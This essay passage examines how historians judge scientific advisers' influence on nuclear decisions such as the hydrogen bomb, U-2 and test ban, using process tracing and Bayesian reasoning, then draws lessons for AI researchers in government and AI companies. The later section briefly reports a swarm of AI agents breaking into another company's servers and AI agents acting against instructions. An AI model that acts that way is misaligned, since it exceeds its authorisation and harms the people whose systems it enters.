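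The definition of influence is also hard to apply when a decision had several sufficient causes. Suppose the Soviet halt alone would have made Eisenhower stop testing, and so would PSAC's advice alone. Removing either one wouldn't change the result, so by a strict counterfactual test neither made a difference, even though the tests would have continued with neither. It helps to ask instead why the decision came when it did and on the terms it did. Public pressure might have stopped the tests at some point, but it doesn't explain why Eisenhower made his offer the day after the Geneva experts finished their work.

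### Selection as a problem of inference

If a president appoints people who think as he does, their advice will match his decisions even if he never listens to it. Historians usually examine this problem one appointment at a time. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, examined it in records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their foreign policy advisers from 1947 to 1988. They used biographical details to estimate how readily each of 1,134 people would favour force. They also classified 950 decisions about adversaries as conflictual or cooperative.

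Differences between administrations accounted for only about 4 to 18 per cent of the variation in advisers' hawkishness, so presidents did not simply hire people like themselves. Meetings in which hawks did more of the talking produced more conflictual decisions. Other things equal, the expected number of such decisions per meeting was 0.14 with the most dovish group of advisers and 0.42 with the most hawkish. The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, though eight presidents are too few to settle this.

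Presidents also choose whom to invite, and one who already wanted a confrontation might have invited hawkish advisers. Jost and colleagues therefore took account of each meeting's topic. In a separate check that ignored the meetings, they found that the United States got into more military disputes in months when its most senior advisers were more hawkish. This makes selection a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out. *Foreign Policy Appointments* (2024) analyses a mathematical model in which a leader chooses an appointee while anticipating that person's influence in a crisis. A president who thought that far ahead might hire someone unlike himself to get advice he expected to need, in which case the adviser would change the decision as the president had planned.

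These results are about averages, so they can't show that PSAC mattered in 1958. Readiness to use force is also different from an opinion on a test ban. In a single case, historians can best avoid the selection problem by looking for a question nobody could have foreseen when the president appointed the adviser. Edwin Land's advice on the U-2 meets that condition.

### The official's position before and after

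An official's earlier papers are useful mainly when they show that the official first preferred something the advice opposed. Eisenhower, for example, first planned to put the space programme in the Defense Department. If he had favoured a civilian agency all along, PSAC's advice would look unnecessary, although it might still have kept him from changing his mind. A change of position can also have more than one cause, as the Interim Committee's reversal of June 1945 did.

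Comparing an official's position before and after receiving advice assumes that the official had a definite position beforehand. In a May 2026 interview with Thomas for the American Institute of Physics, Alex Wellerstein argued that people often half-know things, and that diplomatic historians tend to assume a person either knows something or doesn't. He compared half-knowing to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's account of the discovery of oxygen, in which there was no single moment of discovery. Intentions can be just as unsettled. In December 1949, Truman may have been undecided about the hydrogen bomb without having an open mind about it.

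### Reasons given in private

Officials who defend a decision in public have a motive for citing experts. John Marburger, President George W. Bush's science adviser, gave an example in *Science's Uncertain Authority in Policy* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2010). Before the invasion of Iraq, a CIA analyst judged that some aluminium tubes Iraq wanted were probably for a nuclear weapons programme. Energy Department scientists, who were probably the world's leading experts, disagreed. The administration used the CIA's judgment. Marburger was not in the meetings, but he suspected that the officials already felt an invasion was necessary and were building something like a legal case, for which they needed only a qualified expert on their side and some room for doubt about the others.

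Private explanations are better evidence, but the audience matters. When Eisenhower and Gorbachev credited scientists with changing their views, they were talking to scientists. Dulles's April 1958 memorandum on the test ban is more informative because he was explaining himself to Eisenhower and had no need to flatter the scientists. He treated their argument as secondary.

Even a private complaint about pressure may not show that the pressure changed a decision. According to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman grumbled that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into the weapon, yet he seems to have had little doubt about what he would decide. He may have resented the pressure without disagreeing with what the military wanted.

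### Comparing similar decisions

Ideally, a historian would compare two decisions that differed only in the advice. The decisions that followed the Scientific Panel's welcome report of June 1945 and its unwelcome letter of August come fairly close. Eisenhower's test policy in 1957 and 1958 is a weaker comparison. The same president heard weapons physicists argue for testing and then PSAC argue against it, but in between the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and announced its own halt to testing, so much more than the advice had changed.

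Chance events occasionally allow a better comparison. Roosevelt's death in April 1945 replaced the president but left his atomic advisers in place, and policy on the bomb hardly changed. This suggests that the policy did not depend much on Roosevelt's personal preferences. It does not show whether the advisers kept the policy going or whether a project that large would have continued under almost anyone.

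Comparing advisers with each other is difficult. Florida International University's *Advisory Influence in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a summary of a talk by the political scientist Robert Schub, reports that hawks tend to get their way because other people defer to them. It also reports that conservative leaders are especially likely to defer to hawks, and that experience and social connections give advisers no extra influence. If this is right, Teller and Bethe could have made equally good arguments to the same president and got different results.

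### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists call the close study of evidence from within a single case, used to judge between explanations, process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts this evidence by what it can prove. Failing a "hoop" test eliminates an explanation, but passing does not confirm it. A "smoking gun" strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does not refute one. Weaker clues are "straws in the wind". A rare "doubly decisive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

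Collier illustrates the tests with a Sherlock Holmes story in which somebody drugs a stable boy by hiding opium in his curry. Only a member of the horse trainer's household could have put curry on the menu that night. The clue is a smoking gun for the household's involvement and a hoop test that an outside suspect fails.

The basic hoop test for scientific advice is whether it reached someone who could act on it while the choice was still open. Szilard's petition fails because it never reached Truman. The October 1949 report against the Super passes easily, but this shows only that the advisers had access at the right time.

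The strongest evidence would be a private paper in which an official dropped an earlier plan and named the advice as the reason, preferably when writing to someone with no stake in the advisers' reputation. Historians have not produced one for Hiroshima, the hydrogen bomb or the test ban, though Dulles's memorandum comes closest. But Dür warns that researchers who demand evidence for every link in the causal chain can wrongly conclude that there was no influence, especially when the persuading happened in private.

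### What a seven-minute meeting is worth

Historians can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change their confidence in an explanation. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, recommend comparing specific rival explanations, because the same evidence can be strong against one and weak against another. In their example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is strong evidence of guilt if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker if the other suspect is a bitter ex-spouse who could have planted it.

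Truman's approval of the hydrogen bomb makes a convenient illustration, though all the probabilities here are invented. Lilienthal timed the meeting of 31 January 1950 at seven minutes, according to Oxford University Press's blog. Consider two claims:

- *Open:* Truman would have waited if his three advisers had recommended waiting.
- *Closed:* Truman would have gone ahead whatever they recommended.

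Suppose a historian begins by giving each claim a probability of 50 per cent. If Truman's mind was closed, so short a meeting was very likely, say 80 per cent. If it was open, a short meeting was still fairly likely, because the three men arrived with a signed recommendation and only Lilienthal wanted to discuss his doubts. Call that 50 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives:

Probability of "open" = (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.25 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.38

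So the seven minutes should lower the historian's confidence from 50 to 38 per cent, a smaller drop than the anecdote seems to justify. Another historian might think that an open-minded president would have finished so quickly only one time in ten, in which case confidence should fall to 11 per cent. The two historians disagree only about that probability, and Fairfield and Charman think the method is useful partly because it locates disagreements like this. They also caution that numbers in this kind of research are partly arbitrary. Scholars still dispute whether the method is worth the trouble, and *Understanding Bayesianism* is a reply to those who doubt that it is.

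Truman had also told Acheson by 19 January that the Joint Chiefs' paper made sense, and he had all but decided. If this was three times as likely with a closed mind as with an open one, it alone lowers the probability of "open" from 50 to 25 per cent. Treating the seven-minute meeting as independent evidence would lower it further, to 17 per cent, but this would count much the same fact twice. If Truman had nearly decided by 19 January, a short meeting twelve days later was likely on either claim. If the probability of a short meeting was then 75 per cent under "open" and 80 per cent under "closed", the meeting lowers the probability of "open" only from 25 to 24 per cent.

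Even a very low figure would apply only to the advice Truman received at the end. The Joint Chiefs' paper was also advice, and Oxford University Press notes that Johnson sent it straight to Truman, bypassing Acheson and Lilienthal. Truman's mind may have been closed on 31 January partly because the paper had persuaded him. Historians also can't infer from the meeting's length how he would have answered Fermi and Rabi's proposal for a mutual pledge, since nobody there put it to him.

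### The tests applied

The table applies these tests to eight of the decisions. The last column gives the most likely effect of the advice.

| Decision | Position before the advice | Best evidence about the advice | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating the atomic bomb, 1941 | No firm policy, and Bush himself had doubts | Roosevelt acted when Bush brought him the British findings | Changed the decision and its timing |
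| Using the bomb on Japan, 1945 | Officials assumed they would use it | The Interim Committee recommended use before the Scientific Panel reported | Ratification |
| Height of the explosion, 1945 | Officials in Washington had no view | Scientists' calculations settled it | Changed the terms |
| Hydrogen bomb, January 1950 | Truman had probably not considered it before October | He read the opponents' case and went ahead | Little from opponents; advocates may have affected the timing |
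| U-2 spy plane, 1954 | The air force had rejected the design | Land and Killian persuaded Eisenhower | Changed the terms and probably the timing |
| Suspending tests, 1958 | Eisenhower had been interested since 1954 | Dulles found PSAC persuasive but put political costs first | Probably helped, along with other causes |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Soviet leaders still defended missile defence in 1967 | Soviet scientists heard the American argument, but the leaders' reasons are unknown | Unresolved |
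| American seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | The Soviet government had resisted foreign inspectors | Velikhov won approval over a weekend | Changed the decision |

The effects of the advice are clearest where officials had no opinion or had previously said no, partly because the tests can seldom detect advice that gave an official the confidence to act on an existing preference.

### Memoirs, hearings and closed files

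Participants have reasons both to exaggerate their influence and to deny it. Dür observes that lobbying groups may inflate their importance to impress their members, or play it down so that opponents don't organise against them. They also misjudge each other's influence. In European trade policy, campaigning organisations complain that business has all the influence, while business lobbyists complain about the influence of campaigners. Scientists had similar motives, which is a reason to distrust Teller's modesty about his part in the Strategic Defense Initiative.

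Memoirs can also misreport what an adviser recommended. Galison and Bernstein suggest comparing Teller's 1962 book *The Legacy of Hiroshima* with his letter to Szilard of 2 July 1945. In the book, Teller regretted that the United States had bombed Hiroshima without first demonstrating the weapon. In the letter, he declined to support Szilard's protest and wrote that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal. He may not have been entirely candid in 1945 either, but he could not have written the letter to protect a reputation he acquired later.

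The transcript of Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing needs particular care. Galison and Bernstein blame over-reliance on it for the misleading picture of two fixed camps. The hearing was meant to decide whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was part of the case against him. Witnesses were describing the 1949 debate more than four years later, when the side a person had taken mattered a great deal. Historians can check some of the testimony against records from the time. Fermi's statement that he had wanted to outlaw the weapon agrees with the opinion he signed in 1949, but someone who read only that statement would not learn that he had urged work on the weapon until that October.

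The transcript of Oppenheimer's security hearing became so important partly because the General Advisory Committee's 1949 report stayed secret until the 1970s. The government published the transcript in 1954, and for about twenty years anyone writing about the committee's advice had to rely heavily on what people said about it at the hearing.

Advisers also kept secrets from each other. Bush and Conant worried in 1944 that the hydrogen bomb would lead to an arms race, but according to Galison and Bernstein they hid this concern from the Manhattan Project's scientists. A historian who read only that year's Los Alamos papers would find no moral or strategic doubts about the weapon, and might wrongly conclude that no senior adviser had any.

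Old mistakes can persist after the files are opened. Wellerstein told Thomas that scholars keep citing pioneering books of the 1980s and 1990s without checking whether those books got their sources right. When Thomas asked whether historians of science pay too much attention to laboratories and scientific advisers, Wellerstein replied that they "definitely have a disciplinary bias towards making scientists the center of our stories". His own book on Truman is mostly about people who weren't scientists.

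This bias can affect which decisions historians study as well as how they interpret them. A historian who starts with Oppenheimer's papers will find the questions Oppenheimer advised on, but may never reach those that generals and budget officials settled among themselves. Dür sees a similar problem in research on lobbying, where case studies concentrate on the most contentious decisions. Even a careful study of every famous dispute over nuclear advice could therefore mislead readers about how often scientists mattered.

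### Effects that a yes-or-no question misses

Officials often accept only part of a recommendation, which makes it hard to classify the advice as accepted or rejected. In 2001, after someone had sent anthrax through the American mail, Marburger's office told the Postal Service how to sterilise letters with an electron beam and what intensity to use. Marburger recounts in *Issues in Science and Technology* that postal staff followed the method but turned up the intensity, and some of the first batches caught fire.

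Partial acceptance can also be temporary. The limited instructions that Truman gave on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 lasted less than six weeks.

Advice can delay a decision without changing it. Truman took almost four months to decide on the hydrogen bomb after Strauss called for an all-out effort, and he would probably have decided sooner if the commission and its scientific advisers had all agreed with Strauss. The opponents largely failed to use the extra time.

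Advisers can also keep an option open for a later government, as Oppenheimer and Fermi did in 1944 by recommending postwar work on the hydrogen bomb. Galison and Bernstein report that Oppenheimer, Fermi and others persuaded a four-man committee under the chemist Richard Tolman to make the same recommendation that December. Oppenheimer also let Teller spend nearly the whole last year of the war on the hydrogen bomb while most of the laboratory worked on the atomic bomb. No official decided to build a hydrogen bomb as a result, but when Truman had to decide whether to pursue one five years later, its supporters could already cite a body of research.

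Advisers' influence is hardest to detect when it prevents harm. Dür points out that a lobbying group may appear to have failed when it has averted a worse outcome. Officials may also drop a proposal because they expect their advisers to object, and the files may then contain neither the proposal nor an objection.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows how little evidence successful advice might leave. The day before the launch, the engineers who had designed the rocket opposed launching because they feared its seals would fail in the cold. NASA officials challenged their evidence, the engineers' managers gave way, and seven astronauts died. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, the shuttle might well have flown safely. Historians would then have found only a postponed launch and some charts that NASA officials had considered weak.

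## What the nuclear record implies for AI researchers in or near government

On 10 February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the atomic scientists' campaign of 1945, held a meeting in Washington on what people working on artificial intelligence could learn from the nuclear age. Experts from universities, companies, think tanks and government took part, according to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, had already reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Many of them propose treaties or inspection agencies. Some writers on AI also consider what scientists themselves can do, and they often take a side in arguments that historians have not settled.

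### Szilard and secrecy

Katja Grace's 2015 study of Leo Szilard was an early example. Grace wanted to check whether Szilard had, as his admirers claimed, foreseen a dangerous technology and acted in time to reduce the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary by the AI research institute that published the study, gives a mixed verdict. Szilard correctly predicted that a chain reaction was possible and could power a bomb. He secretly patented the idea in 1934, but the patent neither kept it quiet nor interested the military.

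Szilard's later efforts at secrecy worked better. He got physicists to hold back many sensitive results, but the secrecy depended on all of them agreeing, and it ended when the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie declined to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace thought Szilard had probably slowed the German project somewhat, though this may not have mattered, because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

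Grace also found that the committee Roosevelt appointed after Einstein's letter does not seem to have caused the American project to speed up later, and historians such as Hershberg agree. AI writers who treat the letter as the start of the Manhattan Project are repeating the popular account.

Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, drew a different lesson about secrecy. According to Hatz's summary, Ord argued from Soviet spying at Los Alamos that ideas would leak even from a very secure AI project, leaving rivals close behind, so researchers should not leave safety work until the last moment. The advice is sound even if spying mattered less than Ord believed, because when nobody in Washington knew about the spy Klaus Fuchs, Bush and Conant still estimated that a Soviet bomb would take only about four years.

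### Races that only one side was running

Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, drew a darker lesson from Szilard. Szilard and other scientists pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared a German one, but Germany decided against a full-scale project in 1942. In the late 1950s, analysts at RAND, a research institute close to the air force, feared a huge Soviet lead in long-range missiles. A 1961 intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four such missiles. Belfield concluded that both groups had sped up the development of dangerous weapons to beat rivals who weren't racing, and that AI researchers might do the same out of fear of a Chinese project. He advised them to make sure a rival is really racing, to be careful about demands for secrecy, and not to give up their power as experts too easily.

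The German example relies on hindsight. *Book Review Roundtable*, a discussion of a study of American atomic spying, points out that the United States could be confident Germany was not building a bomb only after American troops had reached German scientists and laboratories. No physicist could therefore have followed Belfield's first piece of advice in 1941, and Belfield accepts that the scientists were arguably right to act as they did, given what they knew. The advice applies better to late 1944, when Joseph Rotblat learned that there was no German bomb to deter and became the only scientist to resign.

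The missile example doesn't fit the dates. In 1955, more than two years before the Gaither Report, Killian's panel asked the government to give the air force's intercontinental missile the highest priority, and the air force was already developing the missile. Fear of a Soviet lead may have increased the number of missiles, but it did not start the programme. Belfield relied mainly on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb and the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who had been one of the worried analysts at RAND. Belfield blames experts for the arms race much as York did. Greenwood and MacKenzie would put more of the blame on the armed services that wanted the weapons.

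Sometimes the rival really is racing, as the Soviet Union was when it began serious work on the hydrogen bomb before Truman's decision. One reader objected that Belfield had concentrated on cases that supported the warning. Belfield replied that the account was a cautionary tale, not a general pattern, and that somebody should find out which mistake is more common. A 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made a similar argument but conceded that not all such crash programmes are mistaken.

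### Expert communities and the Baruch Plan

Matthijs Maas was more hopeful in a 2019 article on military AI, which argued that organised communities of experts could help to bring about arms control. According to Hatz, several writers suggest relying on such communities, and on shared norms and openness between governments, where formal verification would be too difficult. The case for expert communities is close to Adler's explanation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and has the same weakness. Soviet scientists heard the American argument, but nobody has shown that it persuaded the Soviet leaders.

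Benjamin Wilson, a Harvard historian of science, has also challenged the usual picture of the American experts. In a Harvard Gazette interview about his book *Strange Stability* (*Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*, 2025), he said that strategists were talking about protecting retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, and that they then used the theory flexibly, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. Many of these experts had ties to weapons contractors, and Wilson says they always argued for more research to make better weapons.

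Much of the record fits the claim. The General Advisory Committee opposed the Super in 1949 while calling for more work on battlefield weapons, and the 1963 test ban treaty left the weapons laboratories free to test underground. But "always" seems too strong, since in 1958 PSAC recommended stopping tests that the laboratories wanted.

Zaidi and Dafoe concluded from the attempt at international control that radical proposals can win broad support, at least in the shock of a crisis, and that secrecy can damage both a government's deliberations and the trust that cooperation needs. Bush and Conant's experience supports the point about secrecy, because in 1944 they argued against an agreement whose terms they had not seen. The breadth of support is harder to interpret because, according to Bundy, some people backed the Baruch Plan hoping that Moscow would refuse it. Zaidi and Dafoe also warned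 that this was a single case.

Later writers disagree about why the plan failed. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) thought the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and they warned that rivals would see similar AI proposals as unfair. The warning is sensible, but the historical explanation is disputed, since Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme ten months before the plan and might have refused a fairer one too. A blog post of June 2026, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes*, suggests that the best people can negotiate in good faith and still fail, and that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single monopoly. Baruch's good faith is doubtful, but the limited agreements that governments reached in 1963 and 1972 are consistent with the second point.

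### The argument for taking a post

An AI researcher might take a job in a defence ministry, an intelligence agency or an advisory committee to restrain how the government uses AI. The reasoning is that governments will use AI anyway, and will use it more carefully if someone involved understands how it fails. Insiders also see information that campaigners do not, and they can speak before officials settle on a policy.

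The best nuclear case is Evgeny Velikhov, who in 1986 won approval for American seismic instruments around a Soviet test site. He had two advantages that an adviser cannot count on, the confidence of a leader who had already stopped testing and a partner outside government, Thomas Cochran, with a practical proposal. PSAC was similarly lucky with Eisenhower, who had been interested in a test ban for four years before it advised him in 1958.

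Bush and Conant's attempt in 1944 is the weakest case for scientists' influence, because they had excellent access and still could not change Roosevelt's policy. Their failure gives AI researchers reason to doubt that access alone will be enough.

Researchers in technical jobs may have more effect than advisers do, though not necessarily the effect they want. Oppenheimer and Parsons abandoned the underwater bomb, which left the United States with a weapon suited to cities. People who build AI for armed forces could make similar choices, such as which targets a system can recognise or when it must wait for a human decision. They may think of these as engineering decisions, as the physicists did. A researcher who takes such a job to restrain the military would need to notice these choices early, because officials may later treat them as fixed.

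### The argument that insiders lend legitimacy

The opposing argument is that insiders mostly make a decision look better considered than it was. The best evidence for it is the Scientific Panel's report of June 1945, which officials requested after they had recommended using the bomb.

Wilson thinks that for decades some of the twentieth century's most prestigious scientists served forces they claimed to control, sometimes without realising it. In the Harvard Gazette interview he declined to tell today's scientists how to behave. He has what he calls a hunch that Silicon Valley now supplies some of the most influential experts of this kind.

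Matias (2026) is less cautious in *Strange Stability*, a blog post about the book. Matias, who studies the effects of technology independently of industry, asks whether well-funded people who warn of AI catastrophe are trying to recreate something like the military-industrial complex and the job security it provides. He admits that independent researchers who call for outside evaluation are making a financial argument too. Such interests are a good reason to check what experts say, but they can't show that a warning is false.

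The argument about legitimacy is weakest for the hydrogen bomb. Truman pursued it although the General Advisory Committee had refused to endorse an all-out effort. If he had needed scientists' approval, their refusal should have caused him problems, but the main one seems to have been some trouble recruiting theorists. So refusing to endorse a policy may achieve as little as advising against it in private.

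Both sides of the debate can cite Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, whose 1968 article in *Scientific American* helped turn opinion against missile defence. They have long seemed good examples of insiders who took their doubts to the public, but according to Matias's summary of Wilson's research, their draft supported missile defence, the magazine steered them towards opposing it, and both men had contracts with weapons makers at the time. This damages their reputation for independence more than it reduces their influence, because the public read the article, not the draft.

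### Leaving, and being dismissed

In October 2026, the most public argument about insiders concerned AI companies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, wrote an open letter to researchers at the firms building the most advanced systems, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He granted that there were real reasons to stay, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. But he thought the companies' safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, and he asked people who put safety first to leave. Bengio was also recruiting for LawZero, the non-profit he had founded to build safer AI, which had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany.

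Negotiations over the Baruch Plan, which the letter cites, lasted for years, and in 1946 only the United States had nuclear bombs. Bengio says instead that the plan was abandoned within a year because neither side would leave the arms race first.

Nuclear history provides little evidence about what a mass departure would do, because scientists never left en masse. Rotblat left the Manhattan Project by himself, and the work went on without him. According to Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from giving his reasons. Bethe stayed out of work on the hydrogen bomb only until the Korean War, and the members of Truman's neglected science committee nearly resigned together. Bengio proposed something larger and more public than any of these.

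Some staff had already left. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) described going to METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI systems. Benton thought competition pushed every leading company to neglect safety, and doubted that governments would find the will to restrain them while outsiders could not see what they were doing. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit that autumn. In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear plants. This precedent comes from reactor safety, which concerns regulators and operating rules more than advice to presidents.

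At about the same time, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that they had followed its mission and working norms, and that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how a swarm of its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said the company told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

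OpenAI gave a different account. In a statement quoted by Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company said an investigation found the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the information was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

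Disputes like this are hard to judge because an insider who works with outsiders has to share some information with them. The army faced a similar problem in 1945, when Szilard's petition circulated at the Oak Ridge laboratory. According to the Nuclear Museum, military authorities stopped it as a security risk because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. The concern was reasonable, but it also gave them a convenient reason to stop the petition.

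Jasmine Wang, one of the three, had also worked in government, leading a team at Britain's state institute for AI safety before returning to OpenAI in 2025. Accounts of what researchers have changed from inside such institutes, or inside defence and intelligence agencies, would be better evidence for the argument about government posts. But people in secret work can seldom publish such accounts, and people who resign in protest have more reason to write than colleagues who are content. The public record therefore tends to make insiders look less effective than they are.

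### Where AI differs from the bomb

The United States government owned the atomic bomb, so scientists had to persuade officials, but private companies own the leading AI systems. Company researchers therefore have a chance to influence what gets built before any official hears of it. Advisers in government have less influence, because a minister they persuade may have no power over the company. Company staff are also easier to silence than PSAC's members were, most of whom had jobs elsewhere. Governments still have some importance, since, as Benton points out, companies that agreed to slow down together would currently risk breaking competition law.

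The AI debate is also much more public than the nuclear one was, which helps campaigners. In September 2026 Bengio told the UN Security Council about AI agents that had acted against instructions (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He later wrote that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had said much the same there. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition about the pace of AI development. No general could hold it back as Groves held back Szilard's. But the most important facts are still inside the companies. Benton thinks a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. If that is right, insiders still have knowledge that campaigners cannot supply.

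Expertise is spread across many companies and countries, which reduces the influence of any one group. A government that dislikes one expert's advice can easily find another expert, and a company can replace people who leave. Withholding research is also harder, and even in 1939 one physicist's refusal to take part was enough to end an attempt to do so. Belfield disagrees, arguing that a crash programme could not succeed without the best scientists and that researchers' opposition has already slowed American work on autonomous weapons. The survey he cites for the claim about autonomous weapons shows that researchers opposed the work, but not that they slowed it.

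Decisions about AI also come faster. The American case against missile defence took eight years to get from a conference in India to a treaty, and an argument that spreads that slowly may come too late to affect AI policy. Speed favours people who are already in post and have a proposal ready. They may also benefit because officials facing something new have had less time to make up their minds, as in 1941. But haste can exclude good ideas. In January 1950, nobody had worked out Fermi and Rabi's proposal in time for Truman to consider it.

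The technology also differs. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that a country can run power reactors without the steps needed to make bomb material, while no such line separates peaceful AI from harmful AI. A researcher who turns down defence work may therefore still contribute to a military system. The lack of a clear line also makes treaties harder to verify, though Hatz reports one study, by Baker (2023), which argues that inspectors could monitor physical things such as computer chips. Researchers who work on verification should remember the test ban debate, in which opponents used doubts about the instruments to argue against a treaty.
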